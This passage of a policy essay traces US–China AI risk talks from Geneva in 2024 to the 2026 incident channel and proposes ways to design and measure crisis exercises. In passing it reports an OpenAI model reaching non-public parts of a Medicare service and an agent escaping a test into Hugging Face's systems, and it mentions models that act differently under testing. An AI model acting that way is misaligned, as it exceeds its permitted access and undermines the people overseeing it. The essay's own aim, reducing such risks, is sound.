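The talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Ryan Hass, on Brookings' podcast, calls the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic"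 and says the two sides expected different agendas.

Hass attributes this to poor preparation, but the two governments may have wanted to discuss different things. Washington had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and after the Geneva meeting Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. If Beijing mainly wanted to talk about those restrictions, its choice of delegates made sense. Better preparation would clear up a misunderstanding about the agenda, but it wouldn't help much if the two governments wanted different agendas.

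The Geneva talks are also evidence that the unofficial dialogue had not taught the governments much. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had held nine rounds and had learned to send each other memos in advance and to check whether they meant the same thing by the same word. The governments could have copied these habits with little effort, but they still arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

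### A pledge that cost neither side anything

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has pointed out that the dialogue's experts reached the same conclusion first. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead credits the Geneva talks for the leaders' statement.

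MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either government had to be persuaded to keep humans in control. They think each had its own reasons for doing so and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce their shared position.

The United States promised less in its 2024 joint statement with China in Lima than it had already promised on its own. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision. If an AI system misread radar data and reported that missiles would land in ten minutes, and the president then ordered a retaliatory strike, the order would not break the Lima pledge because a human had made the decision.

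The review also complicates Kahl's point. He ran the Pentagon's policy office when the review was published and joined the dialogue afterwards, so the American experts may well have got the principle from their government.

The Chinese side is harder to judge because Beijing had said less in public about AI in its nuclear forces. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably on that side. Chinese participants could have told their officials that the Americans took the issue seriously and that a joint statement wasn't a trap. No published briefing note or recollection from a Chinese official shows that this happened.

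The wish to announce something at the summit explains the statement's timing quite well, even if experts had no influence on it. Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, two months before leaving office, and the two sides could easily agree in time on a statement that required neither army to change anything.

Such a pledge shouldn't make either government trust the other much more, because a state with hostile aims would sign it as readily as a peaceful one. I wouldn't call it worthless, though.

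A general in either country who wants to automate more of the nuclear launch process now has to argue against his own president's public position. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS wants to build on the pledge by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules for AI in nuclear command systems, since he thinks a complete ban there is unrealistic. Detailed rules would start to require concessions, so accepting them would reveal more about a country.

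### Two years of silence and a new model

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held five rounds. Since the experts kept meeting whether or not the governments were talking, their meetings can't explain why the official talks stopped or why they resumed when they did. The meetings may have helped, but something else must have changed.

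In May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The most obvious explanation is Anthropic's announcement five weeks earlier, on 7 April, that its new model, Claude Mythos, had discovered previously unknown security flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the talks. Instead of releasing Mythos publicly, Anthropic let selected organisations use it to protect their own systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

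Both governments had reason to worry about such a model, but their concerns differed. Chinese officials presumably feared that Americans could now find security flaws in Chinese software before anyone in China did. Bessent said the talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither concern gives a government much reason to slow its own AI development. Mutual restraint would be easier if each government feared its own systems.

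Chinese experts had asked for official talks before Mythos. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for them at Davos in January, and Fu Ying, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at Munich in February. The governments did not act until May. As with missile defence in the 1960s, leaders seem to have taken up the proposal only when they had their own reasons to want it.

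Trump and Xi also needed results for their meetings. Hass points out that they announced the dialogue knowing they would see each other again in September, which committed them to showing some progress by then. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen weeks, the week of the next summit.

In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compares the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit and finds that both promised stability but meant different things by it. She calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity".

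Some people in China saw the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The Chinese survey respondents who took an American de-escalation as proof that pressure works reasoned in a similar way. State media may have been writing for a domestic audience, but an American negotiator couldn't be sure of that.

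### How the AI incident channel came about

The new dialogue's first AI exchange was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng led the dialogue (Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* gives the ministry's wording).

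The delegations matched this time, since the heads of both were economic officials with the authority to make a deal. But MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted senior officials to bring technical experts from the relevant agencies, and neither government has said whether any attended.

Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House announced the AI incident channel late that night, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day.

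The two announcements are only a few sentences long and use different terms for AI. The American one describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government's text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

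Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A Chinese officer who knows that meaning might assume that an "SI incident" must involve an extremely advanced model, but in Washington's usage the term could also cover a simple drone hitting the wrong ship. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams spent years on their glossaries to catch problems like this.

The unofficial dialogue can more plausibly be credited with the channel than with any other official outcome, because experts from both countries had proposed the idea and some of them had governments that listened. On 12 May 2026, four months before the governments agreed to the channel, Xiao Qian of CISS proposed communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. Kahl had suggested that the two countries agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled weapon does something unintended. Cai Cuihong of Fudan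 University also called for incident reporting and early warning that May.

But most officials would think of a hotline first anyway, as Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. Such a match is therefore only weak evidence that the experts influenced the governments. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is initially a 30 per cent chance that the experts had a real influence on what the governments chose. If they did, the governments would settle on an incident channel 80 per cent of the time. If they didn't, leaders looking for an AI agreement would still choose one 60 per cent of the time. Seeing the channel then raises the chance of influence from 30 per cent to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36 per cent.

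A more unusual match would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the governments adopted a list of incident types that closely followed the experts' draft, and that the chance of this was 40 per cent if the experts had influence and 2 per cent if they did not. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 90 per cent that they had influence. So the details of the channel, once the governments settle them, will be better evidence of whether the experts had influence than the channel's existence is.

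Other events gave the governments reasons to want a channel. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions the case, and the same thing could plausibly happen to a Chinese government database. Beijing might mistake the intrusion for espionage, and Washington would want a quick way to explain it. Mythos had already made officials worry about AI and hacking, and the governments needed an AI result for the September summit. Together, these causes could explain the channel even if no scholar had proposed one.

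### Who answers the phone

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents count, how quickly a government must report one, or what the other should do when it gets the message. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*).

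The delay isn't alarming yet, since the agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres came almost two years after a summit. But AI is developing much faster than missiles did.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, gave the fullest public outline of what the next round should settle. Its writer talked to people including a core participant in the US–Chinese track-two dialogue. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the writer reports that time was short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific questions in November. They would first need to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

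The last item is the most interesting because it would make using the phone line an obligation, but it is also the least likely to survive negotiation. Washington might not accept a penalty for failing to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of its best model. Telling Beijing could reveal what the model can do, and the company might not have told Washington either.

The writer's sources include a participant, which suggests that track two may now matter as a way to work out the details of the leaders' one-sentence agreement. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion on that subject. Edelman is similarly modest about his own dialogue. He doesn't think track two can ever claim more access than official talks, but he says busy officials lack the time to develop ideas in detail and rely on outsiders to do it.

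At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This second channel may matter as much as the first for AI accidents, because a drone that fires by mistake is both a military crisis and an AI incident. But the extra channel could make things worse if the American duty officer uses one line while the Chinese officer waits by the other.

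Even a well-run line would only let Green-Land report its accident. Blue-Land would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### The scientists' statements

Computer scientists have run a separate effort, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues began at Ditchley Park in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Prominent signatories of their statements include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from China.

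These scientists went much further than the governments have. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI. An AI shouldn't copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about what it can do. In Venice that September, they asked countries to prepare together for AI emergencies, with an international body to coordinate the work.

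The Chinese signatories had some of the access to government that made Soviet physicists useful in the 1960s. Xue Lan, for example, has chaired a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. The group first met only weeks before the Woodside summit, but ministers were preparing for Bletchley at the same time, so the timing is weak evidence that the group influenced the Woodside talks.

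The closest thing to evidence that the scientists' work influenced policy is the agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described. It includes the question of what counts as a serious loss of control, which the scientists had tried to answer in Beijing two years before. But anyone who wanted to run an incident line would have to ask that question, so it would be much stronger evidence if the governments adopted one of the scientists' definitions. So far, the official agreements contain none of the scientists' red lines.

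The scientists also haven't persuaded Trump. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). An agreement to slow down AI development would probably require both leaders to fear losing control of AI, though an incident channel does not.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

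Bessent set out his hopes for the year's third summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

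Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

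These would be very different promises. Suppose an admiral orders an attack with 200 drones that pick their own targets. The admiral has kept the second promise, because a human launched the operation, but has broken the first unless someone was involved in each drone's choice. The second promise also leaves out small operations, even though a patrol boat that fires by mistake could start a war too.

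MacCarthy and Schonander's argument about the nuclear pledge applies even more strongly to the weaker version, because no government is about to let software start a major operation by itself. The stronger version would restrict weapons that both militaries have reasons to want. Without an agreed text, we can't know which version the presidents had in mind, and for now the main evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account.

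The idea had come up in the unofficial dialogue, where, according to Lu Chuanying, the players kept returning to the need for a human in the loop. But the phrase is much older than the games, and the American military already had a policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. In May, Sun had suggested extending the nuclear pledge to more countries and adding detail to it. According to Bessent, the presidents instead extended the principle to conventional war and added no detail, so if they were following the experts, they did so loosely.

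Other reports from Shenzhen are hard to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. It also says they agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters described that as still unsettled, so relying on the article would be unwise. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says Trump and Xi took opposite positions on the day of the meeting about whether the world should regulate AI together.

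It's also unclear whether the separate round of the dialogue took place. China said the next exchange would happen "in November", while the White House said "by November". On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December neither government seems to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. If the round was delayed, the governments missed the first deadline they set themselves, though a delay of a few weeks would hardly matter.

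### Warm words and fewer chips

The presidents were very courteous to each other. Xi met Trump at the airport, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" the countries would never have a problem (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

On the Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In the interview announcing the military agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI technology.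 In July, foreign users still could not use the most capable version of Mythos.

The chip rules broke no promise, because Washington had deliberately kept chips out of its proposal for the incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July for keeping the two subjects apart, on the grounds that cooperation on AI risks doesn't depend on what happens to export controls. The rules therefore don't show that the talks failed, but they do show how Washington judges China. Washington reduced the risk it was already taking, whereas a government that had come to trust China more would presumably worry less about what China might do with a faster chip, and might be willing to take a small risk to find out.

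The same week can also be read more hopefully. Xi went ahead with the summit three days after the new restrictions and, if Bessent is right, agreed to something on AI, which may mean the two governments have learned to keep the subjects separate. But Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, so he had strong reasons unrelated to AI to avoid a quarrel.

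Edelman describes his own dialogue as a product of mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that description fits the official record at least as well. Each government has agreed to things that would serve it even if the other were hostile. An American official who thinks the worst of China would still want China to warn the United States about an escaped model and a human to approve an attack, and would also want to withhold chips from China.

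The drawback of this separation is that if the AI talks leave out chips, access to models and anything else that either side would find painful to give up, neither government can use them to show good faith by giving up something it values. The two governments could meet for years without learning whether the other would keep a promise that was painful to keep. The incident channel is the most likely exception, because a government makes a real sacrifice when it reports an embarrassing failure before its rival finds out, and a hostile government would be less likely to do that.

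## How to design and test exercises on advanced AI

Officials will probably report an embarrassing AI failure to a rival government faster if they have practised the call, and exercises could give them that practice. Organisers could also learn much more about whether exercises work by writing down what they expect beforehand and comparing participants with similar people who haven't attended yet. Either aim means doing some things differently from the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, who mainly wanted a frank conversation.

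### Names, teams and scenarios

Invented countries are a good way to start because they let players speak freely, but they make the game less realistic. For example, they don't show which office in Beijing would answer a call. Organisers can avoid this problem by keeping the invented names but giving each country a copy of a real government's organisation chart.

Mixed teams work well for drafting a procedure together, but they hide how the two countries' players differ. Before each team discussion, organisers could ask every player to write down privately what they would decide, labelled only with their nationality. This takes five minutes and shows where the two groups differ, though some players may write more cautiously because they know someone will read their answers.

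Both sides should write scenarios. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants mutual exchange on AI safety but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An exercise written entirely by Americans could look like such a framework. But if both sides write, each team may produce a story that blames the other country. To prevent this, organisers could ask each team for a scenario in which its own country makes the mistake. They should also ask for a future in which AI goes well, because working through detailed disaster scenarios tends to raise people's estimates of the danger.

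### Who should come, and how often

The Cold War scientists who influenced policy could reach someone with the power to decide, so at least a few participants on each side should have such access. These participants will be less candid, because someone who is briefing a minister the following week has more to lose from a careless remark than a professor does, and is more useful to the other side's intelligence service.

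Exercises on AI also need engineers from the companies that build it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety specialists know most about the risks of advanced AI, but governments have the authority to handle a crisis. A former diplomat can decide whether to call Beijing, but may not know whether a company could trace an escaped model within an hour. People from industry do attend some unofficial talks, including the four-day meeting in Beijing, the eighth in its series, that produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

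However, engineers may know company secrets. Guest and Williams point out that a participant might reveal what a company's AI can do, either deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while discussing which research to fund. China Daily reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", in which the two countries begin with limited information about incidents and discuss cases that are already public. Engineers also face personal risks, so Xiao wants meetings held in third countries or online, and some assurance that researchers who take part won't find it harder to travel afterwards.

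Meeting repeatedly gives people time to get past their first objections. Colin Kahl told a Brookings webinar (2025) that his dialogue had kept "consistent teams" through two American administrations. But a stable group gets expensive, and its members may come to agree with each other more than with anyone at home. Replacing perhaps a quarter of the participants each year would keep most of the friendships and give more people the experience.

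Participants in a regular meeting also need something to produce. The best product is a specific procedure that an official could use, such as a method for investigating accidents. Participants who need an agreed text may hide their disagreements in vague words, so the draft should have room for two answers where the teams differ, as the two glossaries did.

### A precedent at sea

In 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks about safety at sea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the agreement as a model for official talks on AI. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

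In the proposed dialogue, participants would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review each incident. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI that acts in the physical world, such as drones. An unofficial exercise could easily fit into this structure by testing a reporting procedure before officials adopt it.

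The comparison with the sea is limited because captains whose warships nearly collide know whose ships they are, while the victim of an AI agent may not know which country the agent came from or whether any government sent it. Politics can also interrupt regular meetings. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended a series of military dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Unofficial exercises are useful partly because they can continue during such suspensions.

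### Joint or parallel exercises

In *Beyond the AI Race* (May 2026), Xiao proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks, particularly system failures and the danger that a rival misinterprets them. She thinks sweeping agreements are unrealistic for now, and hopes that small practical steps can rebuild enough trust to manage risks. She does not say when the exercises should be joint and when they should be parallel.

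Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which parties work on something together, from coordination, in which they pursue a common goal independently. A joint exercise is collaboration, since Americans and Chinese play in the same room. In a parallel exercise, which is a form of coordination, the two countries would each play the same scenario at home and then exchange an agreed set of answers.

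Parallel exercises are safer when the players are serving officials, or when a realistic game would expose weaknesses in real infrastructure. An American team deciding how to restore power after an attack might have to discuss which substations are hardest to replace, and no Chinese participant should hear that. Parallel exercises are also safer when travel is risky for the participants, or when relations are so bad that a quarrel in the room might end the dialogue.

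Having the teams play separately also has a scientific advantage. If both teams decide to call the other government within an hour, neither can have talked the other into it. But players who don't meet the other team have to guess their rival's reasons, and they tend to guess badly. A government could also send back answers that make it look good.

Organisers can reduce the first problem by having each team predict the other's answers before the exchange. Suppose the Americans say they would call within an hour and expect the Chinese to do the same, while the Chinese say they would wait a day for their leaders' approval. Both teams would then know that a day of silence might not mean guilt. A few retired officials could meet afterwards to discuss the reasons. The second problem is harder. Exchanging answers at the same moment only stops one team from adapting its answers to the other's.

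### Choosing topics

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled 13 people for the newsletter ChinaTalk about what the two governments should discuss. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked in track-two dialogues or AI safety. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on value and on the chance that government talks would make real progress.

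Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

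Thirteen people found through one diplomat's contacts are too small and selective a sample to settle the agenda. The groups may differ because the officials have watched talks collapse, while the others have reason to believe in their own work. An organiser should probably listen more to the officials about what is feasible and to the AI specialists about what is dangerous.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents instead. The team, from Oxford, the Safe AI Forum and elsewhere, compared 44 American and Chinese texts, including regulations and company papers, in their original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

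This is better evidence than a joint statement, because a government has less to gain from misleading foreigners in a domestic technical standard. But the team collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked a Biden order that was a major American source. Governments can also use similar words while pursuing different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

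A topic can be valuable and feasible but still unsafe to share. Bucknall and colleagues favour joint research on verification and shared protocols, but they warn that tests of whether an AI can help someone build a weapon may involve national secrets.

This is a problem for biological misuse, the topic that did best in Kimmel's poll. But players can practise warning each other about a dangerous model without knowing the secret questions testers asked it. Guest and Williams similarly suggest safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally. They would avoid detailed talks on training models with human feedback, which makes AI easier to control but also more useful to a rival.

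At the Brookings event that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges on how to test AI systems for loss of control, including systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred standards and guidelines, which an exercise could also more realistically produce.

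Cooperating on the safest topics demands too little of a government to show whether it keeps difficult promises. A good programme would start with those topics but soon add a harder one, such as what a government should disclose when one of its own companies loses control of a model.

### A half-day drill of the AI incident channel

The United States and China need to practice using the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September because they may have little time to use it. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge the other's role.

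In this drill, an AI agent opens circuit breakers across Blue-Land's grid and cuts power to three million people. Engineers discover that it runs on a Green-Land model and uses rented servers in a third country. Anyone can download the model, so its origin is weak evidence of who is using it. Real incidents can be just as confusing. By Xiao's account, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped contain it.

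Six Americans play Blue-Land and six Chinese play Green-Land, and the two groups swap roles in the next exercise. The facilitator draws one of three sealed envelopes. In the first, Green-Land's military launched the AI agent. In the second, a Green-Land company lost control of it. In the third, criminals elsewhere are using it. Only the Green-Land players who would know in real life learn the answer, so the player representing the foreign ministry may sincerely deny an attack that the general ordered. This avoids the usual problem of everyone knowing from the start that the event was an accident.

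In the first hour, the players have to decide which country calls the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. In this scenario, neither government knows whether the agent is its own, so each might wait for the other to call. The players could try a rule that the country that suffers the damage calls first, within an hour and without accusing anyone. Its duty officer calls the other country's AI emergency contact point, the kind of arrangement Xiao has proposed, and reports on the military line that the call is under way. The other side has to acknowledge the call within 15 minutes, even if it knows nothing about the incident.

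At some point the facilitator should tell Green-Land's players not to answer Blue-Land. According to Kimmel, when the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Blue-Land's players should write down what they infer from the silence and whom they would try next.

In the second hour, the teams decide what to disclose. Blue-Land can share when the attack began, which addresses it came from and a digital fingerprint of the agent's files. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files that lets Green-Land look for identical copies without receiving them. Even a slight change to the files changes the code, so the lack of a match proves little. Blue-Land should not reveal how the agent got in or which parts of the grid are still vulnerable. Green-Land can say whether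 any of its companies has lost a model and how to stop this one, but it won't want to discuss its own cyber operations or everything the model can do.

Suppose Blue-Land starts with a 20 per cent chance that Green-Land attacked, a 30 per cent chance that Green-Land had an accident, and a 50 per cent chance that someone else is responsible. Green-Land then denies involvement. If an attacker or an innocent government would always deny it, but a government that had an accident would do so only half the time, the chance that Green-Land attacked rises slightly, to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.50), or about 24 per cent.

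Now suppose Green-Land sends a command that shuts the agent down, instead of denying involvement. Blue-Land can check within minutes that the command works. Say Green-Land would do this 10 per cent of the time after an attack, 50 per cent after an accident and 30 per cent if someone else was responsible. The chance of an attack falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.15 + 0.15), or about 6 per cent. But the chance of an accident in Green-Land rises from 30 to 47 per cent. Helping makes Green-Land look careless, which gives it a reason to hesitate. The two countries might therefore agree in advance that help is not an admission of fault.

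In the third hour of the exercise, Blue-Land's generals propose disabling computers in Green-Land. Each Blue-Land player has ten minutes to decide alone whether to approve, then decides again after half an hour of discussion. Hurried people tend to favour retaliation, so comparing the two decisions gives some idea of how much extra time the channel needs to give decision-makers.

Finally, everyone moves into mixed teams to draft a one-page incident form, with a deadline for each reply and a second contact in case the first doesn't answer. They also outline an investigation, setting out who preserves the computer records, what each country must show the other within a week, and what happens if either refuses. The organisers log the time of each call and decision so the next group can see whether it is faster.

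Even a successful drill could teach a hostile government how long its rival will wait before retaliating, and which false story would prolong that wait. Serving officials should therefore play it in parallel, each side on its own, while retired officials play it together.

### Measuring whether an exercise works

Organisers should first write down what they expect to change, by how much, and what result would count as failure, and leave a dated copy with someone outside the project. Otherwise, if they hoped for more trust and found more fear, they could claim afterwards that fear of a shared danger was the aim. Participants should also forecast real events, such as whether the two governments will publish a definition of a reportable AI incident within a year. Brier scores would later show whether the discussion had made their forecasts more accurate.

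Participants then answer the same survey before the exercise, just after it and a year later. Useful questions ask for a number:

- If the other government says an AI failure was an accident, what is the chance that it's telling the truth?
- If one of its companies lost control of a model and nobody else had noticed, what is the chance that it would tell your government within a day?
- What will the other country's participants answer, on average, to the first two questions?

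The last question measures understanding separately from trust, and organisers can score it because they have the other side's answers.

To create a comparison group, organisers could find 12 suitable people from each country and choose six of them by lottery to attend now. The others would take the surveys at the same times and attend after the last one, a year later. Some people will refuse to wait, and governments may insist on choosing their own delegates. Organisers can invite those people anyway and leave them out of the comparison.

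Two groups of 12 are too small to show much, though. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

n ≈ 16/d²

people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large effect of 0.8 requires 25 people per group, and an effect of 0.4, the average in the experiments on contact between groups, requires 100. With 12 people per group, d has to be at least √(16/12), or about 1.15. If the true effect were 0.4, such a study would detect it only about 15 per cent of the time, so a disappointing result would say very little about whether the exercise worked.

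Organisers therefore have to pool results. At 12 people per group, they would need nine exercises to reach 100. They can reduce that number by using the first survey to adjust for differences that existed before anyone met. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, the required sample falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, of its original size, and five exercises might be enough. Six or seven would be safer, because people in the same room influence each other and their answers aren't fully independent.

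These can't be successive rounds of one dialogue, because many of the same people attend each time. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, so roughly half would have to use the same questions and share anonymous answers. Even then, the pooled sample would be too small to show whether Americans and Chinese react differently, since detecting a difference of 0.4 between the two countries' effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.4.

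Surveys also can't show whether an idea reached a government. To test this, organisers could deposit a dated list of the exercise's most distinctive proposals, such as a 15-minute deadline for acknowledging a call. They should add a similar number of equally practical proposals from experts who had no contact with the exercise. Two years later, researchers who read both languages would search official texts for all the proposals, without knowing which came from the exercise. If the governments have adopted four of 20 proposals from each source, the exercise probably made little difference.

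The researchers should search older documents too, in case a government already had the idea. They should also interview officials who had no part in the exercise. In China especially, the most important texts may never become public, so a proposal could influence a ministry without leaving a trace outsiders can find.
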